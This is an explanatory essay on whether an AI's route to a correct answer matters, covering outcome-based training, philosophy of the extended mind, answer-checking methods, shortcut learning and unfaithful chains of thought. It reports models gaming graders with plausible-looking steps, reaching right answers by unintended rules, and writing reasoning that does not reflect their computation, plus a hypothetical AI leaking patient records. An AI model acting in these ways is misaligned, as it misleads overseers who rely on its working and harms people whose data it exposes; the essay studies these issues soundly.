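# When It Matters Whether an AI Did the Reasoning Itself if the Outcome Is Correct

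## What it means for an AI to do the reasoning itself

An AI system can give a correct answer without having worked it out. The answer may have been in its training data, or the system may have run a program, searched the web or asked another AI system. People who build, test and use AI systems disagree about how much this matters when the answer is right. Some think only the result counts, much as a client doesn't mind whether an accountant added up the figures by hand. Others think the way a system reached its answer affects how much people can rely on the system later. The disagreement matters for how developers train AI models, what test scores mean, and whether scientists should accept AI-generated results.

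### One question, five routes

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, and AI developers use its problems to test their models. The first problem of the 2025 AIME I asks for the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. The answer is 70, and Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* reprints the problem with several solutions. Suppose an AI system is given this problem five times and answers 70 each time.

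On one occasion, the AI derives the answer. It rewrites 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, which shows that b + 7 divides 9b + 7 exactly when it divides 56. The divisors of 56 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28 and 56. Subtracting 7 from each gives 1, 7, 21 and 49 as the positive values of b, and only 21 and 49 are greater than 9. Their sum is 70.

At other times the system recalls the answer because the problem, or a similar one, was in its training data. This can happen even with a brand-new contest. In *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, a discussion among users of the proof-checking software Lean, Rute and Myers (2025) discussed this concern just after the 2025 exam appeared, since similar problems had been on the internet for years.

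The system can also write a short program that tries every base from 10 to 1,000 and adds up the ones that pass the division test. A computer runs the program and prints 70. The program's output doesn't show that no base above 1,000 would work, whereas the derivation does (once b + 7 exceeds 56, it cannot divide 56), but the total is still right. The system could instead search the web and copy the number from the Art of Problem Solving page, or send the problem to a different AI model and repeat the reply.

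The *outcome* is the final answer, however the system reached it, and is 70 in every case. The *route* is how the system reached that answer, whether by deriving it, recalling it, computing it with a tool, finding it or getting it from another reasoner. *Own reasoning* consists of the steps from question to answer that the model itself carries out, in its internal computation or its written working. *Outsourced reasoning* consists of the steps that a *delegate* carries out, meaning a tool, a person or another model. An *external call* is any request that leaves the model, such as a search, a code run or a question to another model.

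Real cases do not always fit neatly under these terms. A model without internet access or tools is not necessarily reasoning, since it may be recalling the answer, which involves hardly any reasoning. The program is a mixture, because the model turned the digits into b + 7 and 9b + 7 and decided to test the bases one at a time, while the computer did the divisions. Derivation and recall also overlap. Myers, who has served on the committee that selects problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad, observes that much of problem-solving is spotting similarities to ideas one has seen before and working out how to combine them. A model that splits off a multiple of b + 7 has presumably seen that trick many times in training, even if it never saw this problem.

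### Models, agents and rewards

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps work as scratch paper because the model takes in its own earlier text as it produces the next word, but researchers doubt that they always reflect the computation behind the answer. An *agent* is a language model inside a larger program that acts on what the model writes. When the model writes a search query or some code, the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model processes next. Only the three routes other than deriving and recalling need an agent.

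In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, using two fixed rules that counted equally toward the reward, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first rule checked whether the answer was correct. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where the rule could check it. For code, the rule used test cases. The second rule rewarded the model for placing its working between two designated tags. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used no worked examples at this stage, yet the model's responses grew longer as training went on.

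An *outcome-based reward* is a training reward that depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek's accuracy rule fits this definition. Its format rule does not quite fit, since it depends on where the working is placed, but it ignores whether any step is valid. *Process supervision* judges the steps as well as the final answer. The research organisation Ought argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Its example of a task suited to process supervision is a review of the scientific literature. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them has no answer key, but they can check whether each study addresses the question, has subjects who resemble them, was a randomised trial and carries too much risk of bias.

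DeepSeek chose not to train a second neural network to grade reasoning steps, partly because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model can learn to produce steps that look correct to such a grader but aren't. DeepSeek also didn't need this grader for mathematics and code, where a simple rule can check the answers.

A reward that depends only on the final answer gives all five routes full marks, because they all reach the correct answer, 70.

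DeepSeek's training method samples a group of attempts at one question and scores each relative to the rest, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that in a group of six, five attempts reach 70 by the five routes and earn 1, while the sixth gives a wrong answer and earns 0. The average is 5/6 and the standard deviation about 0.37, so every correct attempt scores about +0.45 and the wrong one about −2.24. Training therefore reinforces the derivation and the copied answer equally. A difference can still build up over many questions if one route fails more often than another, but it reflects only how often each route succeeds.

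### Where the system ends

Whether a model did the reasoning itself depends on what counts as part of the model, and there is more than one reasonable answer. Human examiners make a similar choice about contestants. Under the rules in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, a contestant's score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit for good working. Contestants may use scratch paper, rulers and compasses, but no calculator or computer. The examiners therefore score only the answers but restrict how contestants reach them, and they treat using scratch paper, but not a calculator, as part of the contestant's own effort. They make this distinction because of what they want to find out about the contestant, not because of anything in the nature of arithmetic.

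The narrowest of the usual boundaries around an AI system contains the model's weights and the working they generate. A wider one adds the notes the model stores for later use and the code it writes and runs. The widest contains the whole system, including its *sub-agents*, which are other models that the main model gives parts of the task. The program that tests a thousand bases falls outside the narrowest boundary but inside the other two. An answer from another model is the system's own only under the widest boundary, and only if that model is one of its sub-agents. Copying from the web page is still copying under any boundary, because the people who wrote the solutions on that page did the reasoning.

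*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers have moved tasks that a model once had to manage internally into memory stores, reusable instructions and the software around the model. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to add a feature to a large codebase. Stored knowledge of the project, written conventions and automatic checks can make the agent more reliable without changing its weights. The paper describes the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and deliberately leaves aside whether the outside parts are literally part of a mind.

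The question "can this AI solve the problem itself?" may therefore have several true answers for the same product, depending on where the boundary of the AI is drawn. A firm that buys the whole system can draw it around the whole system, but a researcher who wants to know what training put into the weights needs a narrower one. The definition of own reasoning above uses the narrow boundary, which is useful because it separates cases that wider boundaries merge. A wider boundary can be right for a particular purpose, but anyone who uses one should say so.

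### The parity principle and an objection

Philosophers have argued over the same boundary in people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. By the estimate they cite, rotating the shape in imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, which raises the question of why the same operation should not count when it happens on the screen.

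Their answer, now known as the *parity principle*, is that if part of the world does a job we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. They extend the argument from processes to beliefs with the case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who records what he learns in a notebook that he consults constantly. They argue that before Otto looks up a museum's address, he already believes the museum is there, just as someone with a healthy memory believes it before recalling it.

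The principle covers only some outside resources. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without it where it is relevant, has easy access to it and automatically endorses what he finds there. (Clark and Chalmers mention a further condition, that he endorsed the information in the past, but are less sure that it is necessary.) They expect the internet to fail several of these conditions for most people. Another thinker could qualify, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. In the AIME problem, a code tool that is always available to a model would then be a good candidate for part of the system, and a web page that it opens once would be a poor one. Clark and Chalmers also cite a suggestion by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon that searching one's own memory is not very different from searching the outside world. On Simon's view, a model that recalls 70 and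 one that finds it online reach the answer in nearly the same way.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that this confuses being connected to a thinker with being part of the thinking. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, and mock it with the example of a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to it, but no one concludes that they are part of it. Adams and Aizawa hold that one has to look at a process itself to decide whether it is cognitive. They propose that cognition requires *non-derived content*, that is, meaning that does not rest on convention as a stop sign's meaning does.

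Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda (2017) also defended the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, so the dispute is not settled. Adams and Aizawa seem right that frequent use alone does not make a tool part of a mind, but their test for cognition is hard to apply to a language model. Training shapes a model's weights with text whose words have their meaning by convention. If that makes all of the model's content derived, then even the careful derivation of 70 is not cognition, and the test does not distinguish it from copying. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive.

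Much of the practical question does not depend on which side is right. Clark and Chalmers accept that a system loses competence when someone removes its external part, and compare this to removing part of a brain. A user may still need to know what a model can do without a code tool, whether or not the tool belongs to the AI system's "mind".

### Wanting the answer, and wanting evidence about the answerer

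How much an AI's method matters depends first on why someone wants a correct answer. For someone who only needs the sum of those bases, 70 from a web page is as good as 70 from a derivation. Myers makes a similar point about research: an AI that had no original ideas and couldn't construct a proof could still be useful to mathematicians if it knew the whole literature and could point to an old, obscure paper with a similar result.

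A person may also want the answer as evidence about the system that gave it. The AIME's examiners already know that the answer is 70. When a contestant writes it down, they learn something about the contestant's ability, because someone who could not do the mathematics would probably have written something else. If contestants could search the web, a correct answer would be very weak evidence of this. This is why the Olympiad's selection committee tries to remove problems that are already known. In 2019, Myers recalls, it dropped some because they had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s. For the same reason, *MathArena* (2025) tests AI models on newly released contest problems to keep memorised answers out. It also raises the concern that a correct final answer can come from pattern recognition or from brute-force enumeration, such as a program trying a thousand bases.

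Developers train a model on problems with known answers so that it will do well on other problems later, not because they need the answers. A scientist who asks an AI system an open question usually does want the answer, but she has no answer key. Unless she can check the answer in some other way, her confidence in it has to rest partly on what she knows about the system and how it reached the answer.

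## The case that only results count

On the results-only view, a correct answer is worth the same however it was reached. People who hold this view can still think that some AI systems are better than others and that mistakes cause harm. They claim only that once someone has shown that an answer is right, it doesn't matter who or what did the reasoning.

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported the views of researchers on both sides. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that developers are trying to build models that solve important problems and speed up scientific research. He thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount their successes because of how they achieved them. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Bubeck believes the model reasoned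 as a human would, but his argument that it is useful doesn't depend on that.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offered a good example for Bubeck's side. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies on statistical associations so complex that nobody knows what they are, yet it seems to work. But Mitchell also said people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust these systems, and not only in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify.

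There is also a practical argument for judging only the answer, since a model's written working may not show how the model reached it. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the written steps in leading open models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Someone who accepts an answer because the working looks sound may be relying on text that had little to do with the answer. The researchers Quanta interviewed accept that such findings may not carry over to the newest commercial models, but companies keep those models' full working private, which is another reason to check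 the answer instead.

### How people find a claim and how they justify it

Since at least Hans Reichenbach's work in 1938, philosophers of science have separated the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrives at a claim, from the *context of justification*, which is what supports it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses this distinction to explain how scientists can learn from neural networks they do not understand.

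One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. They then measured which inputs contributed most to this accuracy, and three stood out. From these three they defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it related to the signature. Some specially constructed knots violated the first version of the conjecture, so they revised it and proved the following theorem:

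|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) and inj(K) are its volume and injectivity radius, and c is a constant. The proof does not use the network's predictions, so a mathematician who doubts the theorem can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

AlphaFold is a harder case for the results-only view. Duede places protein-structure prediction in the context of justification because the network's output is the finding. No separate proof supports it, so he thinks the network's opacity does matter. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, is more optimistic. He notes that AlphaFold 3 can produce detailed molecular structures where none exist, and that a good record on past tests doesn't guarantee good performance later. But he argues that scientists can still gain knowledge from such a model if they use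 what they already know about proteins to filter or qualify its output. If he is right, biologists don't need to understand AlphaFold's internal workings, but besides the predicted structure they need a way to tell when to trust it.

### The swamping problem

A related argument in the theory of knowledge is that a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the modern debate to this passage. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief to a good cup of coffee, which is no better because the machine that made it is reliable.

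Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of the truth seems to swamp the value of the reliable source. The argument rests on the general principle that a property valuable only as a means to some good adds no value once that good is present. If an AI system's careful reasoning is valuable only because it tends to produce correct answers, then by this principle it adds no value to an answer that is already correct.

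Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue against the principle. They say that anyone who accepts it should also accept its mirror image, that a means adds no value when the good is absent. Good reasons would then add no value to a true belief, because the truth is already there, or to a false one, because the truth is missing. Together with some other plausible premises, this implies that good reasons never make a belief better, which Carter and Jarvis consider unacceptable.

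The main reply, from Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson, is that reliability makes future true beliefs more likely. Suppose one coffee machine makes a good cup 95% of the time and another 50% of the time. A good cup from either machine tastes the same, but the owner of the first has a much better chance of good coffee tomorrow. Similarly, a person who got a true belief from a reliable source is more likely to get other true beliefs later, if they keep using the source and it stays reliable.

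Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that this reply depends on future regularities that may not hold. The reliable machine could break tonight, and today's coffee would be just as good. The objection is serious if the aim is to explain why knowledge is, by its nature, better than true belief. It matters less to someone deciding whether to use an AI system again, since they care about such regularities. Still, the reply doesn't answer Zagzebski's point about the present cup, because the extra value it describes lies in later answers.

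The swamping argument also starts from a belief that is already true. Someone who gets an answer from an AI system usually has to find out whether it is true, and the source's reliability is one kind of evidence. The results-only view therefore works best when the answer can be shown to be right in some other way.

### Checking an answer without trusting its source

Computer scientists have developed several such ways. Proving that a program gives the right output for every input is hard, and testing it on examples gives no mathematical guarantee about the other inputs. A grant abstract on Grantome presents program checking as a compromise between the two.

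Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, set out the method. A *program checker* is a program that tests another program's output on one particular input. It receives that input and output, and may also run the tested program on other inputs. With high probability, the checker accepts if the tested program is correct on every input and reports an error if the output is wrong. The guarantee covers only that output, and the checker does not need to examine how the tested program works.

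A check devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how little computation it can take to check an answer. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The standard method of multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices finds each entry in the product by multiplying 1,000 pairs of numbers and adding up the results. The product has a million entries, so the whole calculation takes a billion multiplications.

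Suppose a delegate claims that the matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker makes a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br). It also multiplies C by r. If C is the product, A(Br) equals Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million ordinary multiplications, and one trial does this three times, so it takes about 3 million.

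A smaller example shows how the check works. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the delegate reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the checker finds the error. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the checker misses it. Two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), reveal the error.

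If C is wrong, at least half of the possible lists expose the error. The difference between AB and C then has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in column j. If the other numbers in r stay fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes one entry of A(Br) − Cr by a nonzero amount. That entry cannot be zero for both lists, so at least one of them exposes the error. A random list therefore misses the error with a probability of at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials all miss it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the number the full calculation needs. These figures are the same whether the model worked out C itself, ran a program or asked someone else. But the model must not learn the random lists before it commits to C, because it could then construct a wrong matrix that passes.

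Other methods require the source to supply more than an answer. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a *certificate*, which lets a checker confirm the answer without trusting its source. For example, a program might return 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21 as its certificate. The checker first confirms that 21 divides both numbers. It then confirms the equation, which shows that any number dividing both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger and the checker doesn't have to search for one.

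For some long computations, the checker can instead question the delegate. In an *interactive proof*, the delegate makes a claim and the checker sends it random challenges, which a delegate with a false claim will almost certainly fail. Suppose the claim is that the expression 2x + 3xy + 1 adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1:

- The delegate adds the two cases for y and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 7x + 2. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
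- The checker picks a random number for x, say 4, for which the formula gives 30. The delegate now has to show that the original expression, with x = 4, adds up to 30 over the two values of y. It sends the formula 9 + 12y, whose values are 9 and 21.
- The checker picks a random number for y, say 5, for which the new formula gives 69. It puts x = 4 and y = 5 into the original expression and also gets 69, so it accepts.

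If the delegate had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a wrong first formula. The right and wrong formulas graph as different straight lines, which cross at most once, so a random x would almost certainly leave the delegate with another false claim to defend. With only four cases, this check takes more work than adding them up. With 30 variables, there are over a billion cases but only 30 rounds of questions, and the checker evaluates the original expression once.

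Proof assistants apply the same idea to mathematical arguments. In Lean, a person or an AI system can find a proof by any method, including a long automated search. The software turns the result into a fully explicit formal proof, and a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules. A fault in the search software may prevent Lean from finding a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Users still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, the assumptions the proof starts from. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, according to Quanta Magazine, although AI developers also release proofs that no such software has checked.

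### Four conditions

Someone who objects to how an AI reached an answer may suspect that the answer is wrong, or that it answers a different question from the one they meant to ask. They may want something besides the answer, or object to what the AI did to get it. The results-only view holds when none of these four objections applies.

The check has to cover everything that makes the answer correct. In the AIME problem, anyone can confirm that the bases 21 and 49 work, because 196 divided by 28 is 7 and 448 divided by 56 is 8. But this doesn't rule out other bases, so it doesn't establish that the sum is 70. A complete check would also use the fact that b + 7 must divide 56. Tests of computer code often have a similar gap, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Freivalds's check leaves a small chance of error, but running more trials can make it as small as the user likes.

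The question also has to be stated correctly. If someone leaves out the requirement that b is greater than 9, the values 1 and 7 also qualify and the sum becomes 78. Lean could verify a proof that 78 is the answer to this altered problem. Likewise, Freivalds's check can confirm that C equals AB when the user needed BA, which is usually a different matrix.

Only results count if people want nothing but the answer, and some people want more. An examiner wants evidence of ability, and Mitchell wants grounds for trusting a system on questions that nobody can easily check. A mathematician may want a proof that explains why a theorem is true, and might be disappointed by a correct one that only works through thousands of cases.

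Finally, getting the answer must not have caused harmful side effects or cost too much. Suppose a hospital's AI system sends patient records to an outside server for analysis. The result may pass every check even though the server's owner now has a copy of the records. Checking the answer also doesn't show whether the system spent ten cents or ten thousand dollars.

The conditions are hard to meet, but many ordinary tasks come close. They also help sort tasks by how much it matters how the AI reached the answer. A formal proof of a carefully stated theorem meets the first two conditions almost perfectly. AlphaFold's predictions often fail the first, because a biologist usually has no quick and complete way to check a new structure.

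### Training on outcomes alone

Training seems to fail the third condition, because developers want a model that will do well on new problems. Even so, they may not need process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, outcome supervision requires at most polynomially more data than process supervision as the number of steps grows, rather than exponentially more.

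In their setting, a learner has a fixed collection of N recorded attempts, each H steps long. Every step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each attempt. It uses half the data to find a set of step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, and then uses these estimates to fill in the missing rewards in the other half. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any *policy* (a rule for choosing each step) is at most a constant times

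H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and C measures how well the data cover the policy's choices. This works because many different attempts pass through the same situation. An estimate that is too high for one step and too low for another could still give the right total for one attempt. But if the errors before the shared situation varied from attempt to attempt, the errors after it could not cancel them every time, and some of the totals would be wrong.

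The theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. It also assumes good coverage, which means that if the new policy often takes a step in a given situation, the recorded attempts must include that step in that situation reasonably often too. This is a strong assumption for a language model that writes one word fragment at a time. Its situation at each point is the entire text so far, so good coverage of situations essentially requires good coverage of whole texts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of a common method for training on human preferences. For such a model, C can grow exponentially with the length of the text, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

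Later work by Ren and Xie (2026), *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measures more exactly how many more attempts a learner needs when it sees only outcomes. When the outcome is a sum of rewards over H steps, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy. This is a factor of H more than the known lower limit with step rewards, which is on the order of H³/ε². But when an attempt succeeds only if every step is right, the outcome is a product of zeros and ones, and any learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts. For 30 steps, their formula implies that a learner may need more than 268 million attempts to get within 1/8 of the best policy. This is like learning the settings of 30 switches from records that show only whether all of them were right.

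*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own attempts, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. It gives a method that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable coverage conditions. It also constructs two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function if the learner sees only outcomes, but polynomially if it sees a reward at each step. These are worst cases, and a model that already solves some of its training problems starts from a much better position. DeepSeek's results show that training on final answers can work well in practice.

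Even where the 2025 theorem applies, it concerns how much reward a policy earns, and the developer decides what earns reward. A developer who cares only about correct answers can satisfy the theorem's assumptions by giving a reward of 1 at the last step if the answer is right and zero at every other step. Copying 70 would then earn the same reward as deriving it, even if the learner observed the reward for every step.

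## Why a correct answer may not predict the next one

If copying an answer and deriving it earn the same reward, the difference may show only when the questions change. Suppose someone changes the AIME problem to ask for the bases greater than 9 in which 17 divides 9997, instead of 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 9997 means 9b³ + 9b² + 9b + 7. Dividing the second by the first leaves a remainder of −2,702, so b + 7 must divide 2,702, whose divisors are 1, 2, 7, 14, 193, 386, 1,351 and 2,702. Subtracting 7 from each and keeping the results greater than 9 gives the bases 186, 379, 1,344 and 2,695, which sum to 4,604.

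A model that derived 70 for the original problem can use the same method here, but one that copied 70 from a web page needs to find another page with the new answer. The program that tries every base from 10 to 1,000 finds 186 and 379 but misses the other two, so it prints 565. All these routes gave the right answer to the original problem, so that answer alone can't show which of them would still work on the new one.

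### The solver and the finder

Two hypothetical AI systems answer competition problems. The solver works out each answer itself, and the finder looks up published solutions. Both get 95% of the test problems right. A tester has one of them, sees only its answers, and thinks it equally likely to be either. She wants to use it on new problems with no published solutions, where the solver would get 90% right and the finder 20%.

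Her expected accuracy on the new problems is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. This is an average across the two systems, because she doesn't know which one she has, and neither system would score 55% itself.

More tests on old problems don't reduce this uncertainty. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that she has the solver by the probability of that result from the solver divided by its probability from the finder. On old problems, this ratio is 0.95/0.95 for a correct answer and 0.05/0.05 for a wrong one. Both equal 1, so the odds don't change. After a thousand such tests, she would know the system's accuracy on old problems precisely, but her estimate of its accuracy on new problems would still be 55%.

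Now suppose she retests the system on ten unpublished problems and it gets eight right. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 1/8. The combined effect is

4.5⁸ × (1/8)² ≈ 2,627

so the odds are about 2,600 to 1 that she has the solver, and her expected accuracy on new problems rises to almost 90%. Six right answers would have favoured the solver by only 2 to 1, and five would have favoured the finder by about 18 to 1.

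This example simplifies by making the two systems equally accurate on the old problems. If the finder got 94% of them right instead of 95%, the tester could eventually tell the two apart using old problems, but she would need roughly 8,400 of them to reach the odds that ten unpublished problems gave her. The calculation also assumes that she knows all these percentages and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. A real system may look up an answer when it can and work it out when it can't. She would then learn more from its accuracy on unpublished problems than from trying to decide which type it is.

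### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in image recognition. In one example, a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by their position rather than their appearance.

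Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Tasks or conditions that differ in this way are *off-distribution*. In the example, a network could tell the moons from the stars by their shape, their position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests with the original layout cannot show which of these rules the network uses, however many are run.

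Shortcuts also appear outside toy examples. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

Neither system made an external call. The star-and-moon network did every step itself and still failed when the pictures changed, so a system's own reasoning can also be a shortcut.

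### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) at the Santa Fe Institute used ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles, to look for shortcuts in newer models. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, they asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the new grid and the rule. In the main version of the test, the models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary code for each colour.

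In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colour codes that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the rule can fail on other rows. For example, if a row has the codes 2, 5 and 7, both rules give 5. If the first two colours swap places, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

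With a medium reasoning budget and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is imperfect because people saw pictures while o3 received number codes, and because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. A model's stated rule may also differ from the one it used, although the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

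An unintended rule lowers accuracy only if later puzzles expose it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) made exposure more likely by introducing 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. One correct grid was therefore weak evidence that the model could apply a puzzle's intended rule consistently.

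The model probably found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others. It got 63% of all grids right. If its chance of success had been 63% on every grid independently, it would have got all ten grids right in only about 1% of the puzzles, but it did so more often than that.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch. It got all ten test grids right in 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each puzzle, and in 58% with 24 examples. Extra examples can rule out shortcuts that fit the first three, but extra tests of the star-and-moon network on the original layout could not rule out shortcuts.

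### What the written working reveals

A tester can't easily tell from a model's written working whether it solved the problem or found the answer another way, partly because training on final answers can reward solutions with wrong steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a DeepMind model on grade-school mathematics. One version generated many solutions and was trained on those with the right final answer, whatever their steps. The other was trained to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision. The first got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second 22.3%.

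Human annotators then read solutions whose final answers were correct. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of solutions from the version trained on final answers and 11.4% of those from the other version. These averages are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both annotators reported gives 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting any error that either reported gives 31.7% and 18.0%.

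In one particularly bad case, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

The study doesn't show that wrong steps like this make a model worse on unfamiliar problems. When Uesato and colleagues tested their models on pre-algebra questions from another collection, all of them got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no clear difference between the types of training. Process supervision may instead have made it easier to tell which answers to trust. A second model estimated whether each solution was correct. When it could skip the 30% of problems it was least confident about, errors on the rest fell about fivefold for the version that imitated people and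 threefold for the other. The researchers say this needs further study.

Even correct steps may have little effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's written reasoning changes during training with an outcome-based reward. Its main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 types of task, including geometry, logic puzzles and matrix manipulation.

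Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut off the working after each token (a word or word fragment) and made the model answer immediately. They then compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full working:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

T is the number of tokens in the working, p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and increases with the difference between them. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give this answer at the start of its working as at the end.

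The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the working is enough to reach the answer without the question. The researchers deleted the answer from the working and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The working scored 1 if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

During training, the causal importance of the model's written reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the model tended to write out slopes and line equations and then use them, but in matrix manipulation its accuracy could improve while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

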